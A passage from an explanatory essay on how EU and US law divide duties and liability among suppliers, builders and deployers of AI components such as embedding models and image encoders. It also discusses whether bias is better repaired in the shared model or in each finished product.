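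Under Recital 103, a supplier also loses the exemption by charging for the component or making money from it in another way, such as through paid technical support. Publishing it on an open platform does not count as making money. An embedding model that a university group posts on Hugging Face is therefore exempt, but a cloud company that charges builders to use the same model would need an agreement with the builder of the screening tool.

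### Are small components general-purpose models?

The exemption makes the definition of a general-purpose AI model important. Under Article 3 of the Act, such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different systems. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative numerical test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. However, a large model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, and a smaller model could qualify if it were general enough.

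A common estimate of training computation is

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

For EmbeddingGemma 2, with 744 million weights and about 2.9 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 1.3 × 10²², or an eighth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out the earlier training of the Gemma 4 models Google started from, and counting it might put the total above the threshold. But the model would still fail the other half of the test, because it produces vectors, not text or images. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is far smaller and also produces only vectors.

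CLIP is harder to classify. The image encoder used in LLaVA has about 300 million weights and splits a picture of the usual training size into 256 pieces. OpenAI passed 400 million pictures through it 32 times, so training it took about 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is well below the threshold, and CLIP cannot generate anything. However, it can sort pictures into almost any set of categories, and developers have built it into many kinds of system, so someone could reasonably argue that it has significant generality. The guidelines suggest otherwise but do not rule this out.

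A reward model often starts as a general-purpose model. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. If a developer converts such a model to output only scores, it probably no longer counts as general-purpose. A reward model that can still write text is a borderline case, while an ordinary chat model used as a judge remains a general-purpose model. A tokenizer is not an AI model.

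On this reading, the exemption covers most free encoders, embedding models, reward models and tokenizers.

### What the builder has to do alone

The builder of the screening tool has the provider's duties but no right to the supplier's help. It may be unable to inspect the embedding model's training data, but it can test the rankings, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's gender. If the tool ranks the women's versions lower, the builder has to correct this, whichever component caused it.

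Testing for racial bias is legally more difficult, because European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows the provider of a high-risk system to use such sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the sensitive data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must not give anyone else access to them. A builder who finds that an embedding model ranks Black applicants lower therefore cannot send those applicants' records to the supplier to help it reproduce the fault.

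Article 4a now also extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, so a supplier in the EU could use sensitive data to test an embedding model before releasing it. But the extension "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection". Exempt suppliers may look for racial bias and publish what they find, but neither Article 4a nor Article 25 requires them to do either.

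### When the duties begin

Builders cannot use Article 25 yet because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for recruitment tools were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

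Tools already on the market when the high-risk rules start come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Later copies of the same type and model get the same treatment, so the builder needs to have lawfully sold only one copy in time. A screening tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

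This could discourage repairs. Replacing a biased embedding model might count as a significant change in design, which would bring the whole tool under the Act's high-risk rules, while leaving the biased model in place would not. Whether a replacement counts may depend on guidance that the Commission has yet to publish. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the series of companies that contribute to a product).

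### How much suppliers should have to share

Article 25(4) does not say what information is "necessary". In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) warns that this uncertainty could discourage investment and lead suppliers to withhold components from builders of high-risk systems. Suppliers with many customers could receive large numbers of broad requests. They might also have to reveal trade secrets, such as source code, or details of security weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

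The paper came out shortly before the EU adopted the Omnibus, but its criticism still applies. The new list of documentation, known limitations and technical access covers only the handover between successive providers of a system, not the agreement with a component supplier.

Some suppliers will not know that a high-risk system uses their component. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that calls an outside web service while it is running, with no prior contact between the two companies. He recommends that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that contract directly with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then obtain what it needed from its own suppliers, and information would pass along the chain. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it.

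CERRE's members include companies and regulators. Several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although the paper states that the views are the author's own. Some of these companies supply AI components and would benefit from narrower duties. Schnurr acknowledges, however, that large companies may have too much bargaining power for contracts to solve every problem, and that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident.

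The proposal would leave a gap where a builder rents an embedding model through a cloud company. The model's developer has a contract with the cloud company but not with the builder, so it would have no duty to the builder under Article 25(4). If the cloud company had not negotiated for the results of bias tests, the builder might never get them. Schnurr recognises that the Act largely does not address these earlier links and asks for official guidance.

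Schnurr's treatment of confidential information is more practical. Suppliers would publish a component's purpose and main functions, and share its test results privately with builders who need them. They could give the most sensitive details to a regulator or an independent body that would check them and keep them secret. He concedes that Article 25(4) does not itself provide a legal basis for this last channel, since it requires suppliers to help the provider, not a third party.

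He also suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more when a component has a greater influence on the system's risks. By that measure, the builder of the screening tool could ask a commercial supplier many questions about its embedding model, because the model directly determines the order of the candidates. A supplier of software that only converts CVs between file formats could refuse most questions.

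### Dividing duties by principle

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, published in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, Teichmann (2026) proposes a more general way to divide duties, based on who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits financially, and who has the skills and resources to act. The article mainly concerns general-purpose models, but its principles can also apply to small components.

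For the biased embedding model, some of these considerations favour holding the supplier responsible and others the builder. The supplier controlled the training and is best able to retrain the model. The builder chose to use it for recruitment and could foresee that a biased ranking would harm applicants. The builder also earns money from the tool, while the supplier of the free model may earn nothing. Teichmann suggests settling unclear cases by asking who has control over the relevant aspect and is capable of addressing it. Both companies have some control and some capability, since the supplier can retrain the model and the builder can replace it.

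Teichmann defends lighter duties for open models on the ground that developers give up control over how others use them. This is a good reason not to make the embedding supplier monitor every product, but a weaker reason to excuse it from testing before release, when it still had full control of the model. The better argument for the exemption may be that small developers lack the capacity to comply. A volunteer or a small research group could stop publishing models if it had to negotiate an agreement with every company that used one.

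### Why the robot is treated differently

An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, if that product needs an independent safety assessment. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The robot's vision software would still be a safety component, because its failure can hurt people.

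Even so, Article 25 probably will not apply to the robot. If the robot counts as machinery, the Omnibus has moved it to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 25 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission has to add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements have to reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, robustness and incident reporting, but they do not have to reflect Article 25.

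The builder of a screening tool will therefore be able to insist on an agreement with a commercial supplier, while the maker of a robot that could injure someone may have to rely on its bargaining power to get one. The robot maker will still need enough information about the encoder to satisfy the machinery rules, so it has a strong reason to ask for that information in the contract. Standards will not help much yet. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the machinery rules have no harmonised standards on AI, although manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act in the meantime.

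A small domestic robot might not count as machinery, because the machinery rules exclude many electrical household appliances. If it connects to Wi-Fi, the EU's radio equipment rules would normally apply instead, and these are still on the list of product laws that can trigger the AI Act's high-risk rules. But since the Omnibus, an independent assessment required only because of radio interference does not make a product high-risk, so the robot would probably fall outside Article 25 by this route too.

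### Claiming compensation for the injury

The woman with the broken wrist can seek compensation without relying on the AI Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs products placed on the market up to 9 December 2026.

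A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people can be expected to use the product and which safety requirements apply to it, including those on cybersecurity. A household robot that does not detect someone sitting on the floor would very likely be defective, since people often sit on the floor at home.

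The woman can claim against the robot's manufacturer without showing which part failed, but she has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

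She can also claim against the encoder's supplier if the supplier is a business. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component makes the product defective and the product's manufacturer installed it or agreed to its installation. This claim is harder to prove because she has to show that the encoder itself was defective. The supplier can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. For example, if the supplier developed the encoder for ordinary photographs and the robot maker used it with an infrared camera, the supplier could blame that choice.

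If both companies are liable, each is liable to her for the full amount. Suppose she loses €60,000 and a court considers the encoder supplier 70% responsible. She can collect the whole sum from the robot maker, which can then seek €42,000 from the supplier under national law. If one company is insolvent, she can still recover the full amount from the other.

The directive allows the robot maker to give up this right in a contract with a small software supplier, generally one with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The robot maker then bears the €42,000 itself. But the injured woman can still sue the supplier directly, and no contract can take that right away from her.

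The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A robot maker that installs such software is liable for its defects. The table shows how liability depends on the supplier.

| Supplier of the defective encoder | Can she claim from the robot maker? | Can she claim from the supplier? | Can the robot maker recover from the supplier? |
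|---|---|---|---|
| Large company that sells it | Yes | Yes | Yes, under national law and the contract |
| Small company with a waiver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Volunteers who publish it for free | Yes | No | Not under the directive |

Whether the directive covers a free encoder from a large company is less clear. OpenAI released CLIP without charge, but a company can publish a free model partly to attract customers to its paid services. The directive's recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks in return for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. They do not clearly settle whether indirect business benefits are enough, so a supplier could argue that its free encoder is not commercial. It could also argue that the new directive does not apply to an encoder it released in 2021, even if the robot containing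 it went on sale in 2027. Neither argument would help the robot maker, because its liability depends on the robot.

### Attacks and missing updates

If someone wore a patch designed to confuse the robot's image encoder, as in the infrared experiments on CLIP, the robot maker might blame the attacker. Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect in the product also contributed to the injury. The claimant would still have to show that the robot's weakness was a defect, and a court might not expect a household robot to resist every attack.

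Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can limit this defence. The standard is what was known in general, rather than what the robot maker's own engineers had read, so the defence would be weak for a CLIP encoder because researchers have published attacks on CLIP and tested repairs.

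The robot maker also remains responsible after the sale for defects caused by software under its control, including those caused by a failure to supply updates needed to keep the robot safe. If a supplier released a safer encoder that fitted the existing robot, and the maker could have sent it to customers but did not, that could count against the maker in court. The directive does not require suppliers of free encoders to produce such a fix.

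### What the rejected applicant can claim

The woman whom the screening tool ranked too low has no similar claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. She therefore cannot claim under the directive for a lost job offer alone, even if she can prove that the embedding model caused it.

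A woman whose job application was ranked by software can turn to equality law, usually by suing the employer. Under EU directives on equal treatment, if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. A ranking that looks neutral can amount to indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify the ranking. But she may have trouble establishing those facts, because she may not know that software ranked her or how it treated other women.

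The employer might recover its losses from the builder if their contract allows it. The builder is unlikely to recover anything from the supplier, because free licences commonly provide no warranty and exclude liability as far as the law permits. The employer or the builder therefore tends to bear the cost of a free component's bias.

A breach of the AI Act would not automatically bring the applicant compensation, since fines go to public funds. Teichmann relies on a proposed AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. The directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so she has to rely on equality law, data protection law and national rules on negligence.

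### A comparison with the United States

American law on component suppliers comes mainly from state courts, many of which draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute. Under section 5, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. A supplier of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective.

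Under American law, the result for the robot could be similar to the European one. A supplier who sold a general image encoder and had no part in designing the robot would have a good defence if the encoder worked as described. The defence would be weaker if the supplier's engineers helped adapt the encoder to the robot's camera. A claimant who argued that the encoder's design was defective would often have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and a repaired encoder such as FARE might be evidence of one. American courts have not settled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product.

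A rejected applicant in the United States may be able to sue the builder as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed in 2024 on the theory that a company selling screening software acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not address the suppliers of the software's components.

US state laws on the most powerful AI models do not fill this gap. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold nearly 8,000 times the estimated training compute of EmbeddingGemma 2. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at large developers of frontier models. A company such as Google may come under these laws because of its largest models, but a group that publishes only small encoders or embedding models does not.

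## Fixing the shared part or the finished system

A court can decide who pays for a biased embedding model without deciding who should repair it. The supplier could retrain the model once for everyone, or each builder could correct its own product. Whoever makes the repair must first know that the fault exists and that it matters, and usually no single company has all the information needed to establish both.

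### Responsibility that ends at the module

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI developers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees agreed that AI can cause harm, but they usually saw preventing it as someone else's job, often in another team or company. Widder and Nafus attribute this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also gives engineers an acceptable reason not to ask what happens outside their own part.

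The people furthest upstream saw the least to worry about. A researcher who had developed a general method for optimising models could not think of any misuse specific to it. An engineer who had built a translation demo from existing components did not take full responsibility for them, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. People closer to the users also left some responsibilities to others. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

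The same division of labour also hurt documentation. One team left its first model card to a contractor, and one engineer had to answer privacy questions about data storage, which only the IT staff understood. A builder therefore can't assume that a model card's author knew the model well.

Widder and Nafus found interviewees partly through existing contacts and referrals, and all but one were men, so the interviews are better evidence of how people justify a narrow view of their job than of how common that view is. Some interviewees took a broader view, and one team's example suggests that an upstream developer can reduce a risk without controlling every use. The team removed pieces of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces, into facial recognition, which identifies them. Customers could still build a recognition system, but it took more work.

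Even a willing engineer may lack the necessary information. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see, often only one or two steps away in the supply chain. The supplier of the screening tool's embedding model may not know that anyone uses it for recruitment, and the builder may not know what text the supplier trained it on.

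Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably, and they doubt that rules based on risk management suit these supply chains. Their conclusion is too strong for a fault like gender bias in a ranking, which the builder can measure with paired CVs. This lack of knowledge matters more for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

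More recent evidence on how much companies can see of their AI supply chains is thin. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that span several organisations as one of nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper from Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of survey respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey, all before attending a workshop on the subject, so the figure is weak evidence about companies in general.

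Information can also lose accuracy as companies pass it along. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins et al.) considers a hiring tool whose developer must explain the tool's decisions but cannot examine the upstream models. Each company estimates how much its own model's output changes when an input changes slightly, and the developer multiplies the estimates together.

Suppose an upstream model raises an applicant's skills score by 1.5 points for each extra year of experience, but its supplier estimates 2. The hiring model raises the chance of an interview by 2 percentage points for each skills point, but its developer estimates 3. An applicant given the combined explanation would expect an extra year to add 6 percentage points, twice the true figure of 3.

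Hopkins and colleagues prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of models in the chain. In simulations with small networks and artificial data, explanations also got worse as chains grew longer. Someone who followed the combined explanation had to change more to reverse a decision than someone given an explanation by a person with access to the whole system. The result applies to numerical estimates, not to plain facts such as a tokenizer's version number, which can pass through any number of companies unchanged.

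### Inventories, notices and installed repairs

Component inventories, often called bills of materials, are meant to record such facts. These machine-readable lists show what a product contains, with details such as each part's version, licence and origin. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads.

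Every inventory had all the required fields, but those fields cover little more than what is needed to identify the model. The fields for limitations, safety risks and responsible use were often empty. The tool may have missed information that suppliers gave elsewhere, and a completed field can still be wrong. A builder who relied on these inventories could identify an embedding model but would seldom learn about its biases.

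An inventory helps a builder who has already heard about a fault, but the supplier can't use it to find out whom to warn. Someone who publishes a model for open download can normally see how many times it has been downloaded, but not by whom. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees worked for a company that released the same software in two ways, as open source and as a download that required an email address. He preferred the second because the company could contact its users. A supplier could send fault notices to those addresses, but they wouldn't reach anyone who got a compressed or retrained copy from an intermediary.

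Software security has a working system for tracking known flaws. Researchers give each flaw a shared identifier, and automated tools check a product's list of components against the list of flaws. Bias is harder to list this way. A buffer overflow is a flaw in any program, but a link between "nurse" and "woman" may be harmless in one product and seriously harmful in another.

A notice is useful only if builders act on it. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use pretrained models. Developers had added, removed or replaced models in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14%), about a third of the rate for ordinary software libraries. They tended to add new models and keep the old ones. Some added a second model to check the first because they had no better way to test it.

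This suggests that many builders would be slow to install a corrected component, but the evidence is indirect. The study does not show how often a correction was available, and companies with paying customers may behave differently from open-source projects. The study may also miss some updates, because software that loads a model from Hugging Face by name normally fetches the latest files unless the developer has specified a version. A supplier can therefore replace a model without any change in the builder's code. That would deliver a repair quickly, but it could also break a search system that still used vectors stored from the old model.

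### The case for repairing the shared part

A repair to a popular component can reach products whose builders would never have looked for the fault. For instance, builders can install the repaired CLIP encoder by replacing one file. If 1,000 builders each had to develop their own defence, they would repeat much of the same work, and some would do it badly.

Many companies that build on a shared model could not fix its problems themselves. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers of AI services may be small companies with no AI expertise, no access to the model and little knowledge of how it works. A small recruitment software company can test its tool with paired CVs, but it may have nobody who can retrain an embedding model. This argument favours central repair when Google supplies a model to a start-up, but local repair when a volunteer supplies one to a bank.

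Some faults are also much harder to remove later. A builder cannot recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded, or replace a tokenizer without retraining. For language models, some of the best evidence for acting early comes from experiments on filtering pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of such text.

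The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The difference matters to a supplier who publishes a model's weights, because anyone can fine-tune them to remove safeguards added later. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. A builder who adds retrieval to a filtered model could bring back some of the capability without changing the weights.

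Filtering training data can also make a model harder to repair later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with a billion weights on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the untreated model more toxic, but it also gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. After treatment, the models that had seen toxic text had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. A supplier might therefore do better to keep some of the bad data if it expects builders to apply such treatments, but should probably remove it if it expects them to do nothing.

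Filtering training data suits dangerous biology because much of the relevant knowledge is in specialised documents that a program can find and delete. Stereotypes about occupations come from huge numbers of ordinary sentences, most of them harmless or true on their own, so there is no comparable set of documents to remove.

A central repair also imposes the supplier's choices on every builder. Fairness experiments by Hopkins and colleagues show a possible drawback. They used more than 10,000 image classifiers that distinguished water birds from land birds. The background, land or water, represented a personal trait, such as sex, that should not affect a decision. The researchers trained base models with penalties of varying strength for treating the two backgrounds differently. They then retrained only the final layer, as a builder might, using a separate fairness penalty.

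Retraining could undo the base model's fairness. But the stronger the original penalty was, the more accuracy the retrained models had to lose to reach a given level of fairness. The choice of penalty in the base model affected the available options more than the choice made during retraining. Builders who fine-tuned all the weights would probably have more freedom than this experiment allowed. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that making a base model fairer can only help the builders who reuse it, even if they share the supplier's aims.

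### The case for repairing the finished system

A property of a component can be useful in one product and a fault in another. A vector that reveals a person's sex may help a hospital find relevant medical records, but it may also lead a screening tool to rank women lower. A supplier who removed this information from an embedding model would improve the screening tool but make the hospital's search worse.

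Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument of this kind in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email can look like any message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the language model. A developer could not stop the model from writing such emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in software that scans email and blocks malicious websites.

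The argument is strongest for misuse that looks just like normal use. It is weaker for knowledge that few people need for legitimate purposes, such as the material removed in *Deep Ignorance*, and for failures that would be unwelcome in almost any product. For example, hardly any builder wants an image encoder that misidentifies a street after an invisible change to the photograph. The harm depends on the product, but the supplier can tell that a more robust encoder would be better without knowing what the product is.

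Interactions between parts are a separate reason to work on the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a suitable crisis response. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been ordinary stress.

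Testing the language model alone would reveal nothing wrong, because its response fitted the crisis plan it received. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report without showing which part to change. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to follow the data from one part to the next, which requires several companies to cooperate. They expect the problem to grow with AI agents, which can choose their tools while running, so some combinations do not exist until a user makes a request.

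The paper contains no experiments, so it cannot show how common such failures are. In one measured example, the control-token repair undid most of the benefit of another defence, and testing either defence separately would not have revealed this.

People whom a system has already harmed also need more than a better component. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. If the screening tool has ranked women too low, the employer can stop using it and reconsider the rejected applicants, and the employer or the builder can pay compensation. The embedding supplier can help prevent further cases by retraining the model, but it does not know who the applicants were. According to the paper, AI supply chains also lack the spare parts and separable components that let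 companies in other industries isolate a failure and correct it easily.

### Dividing duties by role

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software trade association BSA, proposes giving each company duties that fit its role. Developers create models or complete systems, integrators build someone else's model into an application, and deployers use the result for their own purposes. Developers can describe how they designed and trained a model, integrators know what they changed, and deployers see how people use the tool, hear the complaints and can arrange human oversight.

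Under this scheme, the supplier of the embedding model is a developer and the employer is a deployer. The builder of the screening tool is an integrator, but it might also count as a developer because it sells a complete system. The scheme would prevent pointless duties, such as making an employer document training text it has never seen.

However, BSA names few concrete duties. It considers deployers generally best placed to review a system's outputs, which makes sense for spotting an absurd answer. But an employer with 40 applicants for a post has too few to detect a moderate gender bias, while the builder could combine results from all its customers if they agreed to share them.

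Basing duties on what companies know has the same weakness as the AI Act's rule on disclosing known limitations. A supplier who never tested a model would have fewer duties than a competitor who tested carefully. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests basing responsibility on each company's knowledge, control, capacity to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. The regulated user of the system would remain primarily responsible, but a supplier who could easily have run a test would have some responsibility for not running it.

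BSA cites privacy law as a precedent because it distinguishes controllers, who decide how and why to process personal data, from processors, who follow their instructions. Cobbe and colleagues argue that these roles fit AI services badly. The customer is probably the controller and has most of the legal responsibility, but the provider designs the service, offers a take-it-or-leave-it contract and largely determines what the customer's application can do. Assigning responsibility by formal role can therefore place most of it on the company with less control. This objection is weaker when a builder downloads a model and runs its own copy, because the builder then decides when to change or replace it.

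The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers to consider how a system is released. A developer who offers a model over the internet can correct it for every customer at once, whereas one who has published the weights can only announce a new version, which builders may not install. BSA's scheme classes both as developers, but a duty to repair faults after release would affect them very differently.

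### A comparison for 200 products

An invented example shows how the choice depends on cost, effectiveness and installation. Suppose 200 products use the same embedding model, and a bias in it does equal harm in each. The supplier can repair the model for 100 units of money. The new version removes 30% of the harm wherever builders install it, and half of them do. Across all 200 products, the repair removes

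0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

or 15% of the harm. Alternatively, a builder can repair one product for 5 units, perhaps by correcting its rankings after the search, and remove 80% of the harm there. The same 100 units pay for 20 products, so the total reduction is

(20 / 200) × 0.8 = 0.08

or 8%. The central repair does almost twice as much good overall, even though each local repair is far more thorough. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for local repairs to come out ahead.

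| Assumption | Starting value | Local repairs do better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of builders who install the central repair | 50% | below 27% |
| Harm the central repair removes where installed | 30% | below 16% |
| Cost of each local repair | 5 units | below 2.7 units |
| Number of products | 200 | below 107 |

Making the local repairs more effective would not be enough, because even perfect ones would remove only 10% of the harm.

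The starting figures leave out installation costs. If each of the 100 builders who install the new version spends 1 unit on recomputing stored vectors and retesting the product, the central repair costs 200 units in total. The same amount would pay for local repairs to 40 products, which would remove 16% of the harm, slightly more than the central repair would. A replacement image encoder that needs no other changes would cost builders much less to install.

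The example also assumes that every product affects the same number of people. If the 20 largest products accounted for more than about 19% of the harm, repairing those 20 would remove more harm than the central repair. But large companies may also be more likely to install a new version. If the products of builders who install it account for 80% of the harm, the central repair removes 24% of the total. Local repairs then do better only if the 20 largest products account for more than 30%.

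With more money, the two approaches can work together. Spending a second 100 units on local repairs to 20 products whose builders ignored the central repair would bring the total reduction in harm to 23%, compared with 16% if all 200 units went on local repairs. With 1,000 units, builders could repair every product locally and remove 80% of the harm. A central repair that removes only 30% could not match that even if every builder installed it.

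The 30% is the hardest figure to know in advance. Removing most of a gender bias from Llama barely changed the fine-tuned income classifier. A central repair that weak would be worse than local repairs even if every builder installed it. But in retrieval systems, most of a change in the embedding model's gender bias reached the answers. A supplier could find out which case is closer to its own by trying a cheap version of the repair in a few finished products before paying for the full one.
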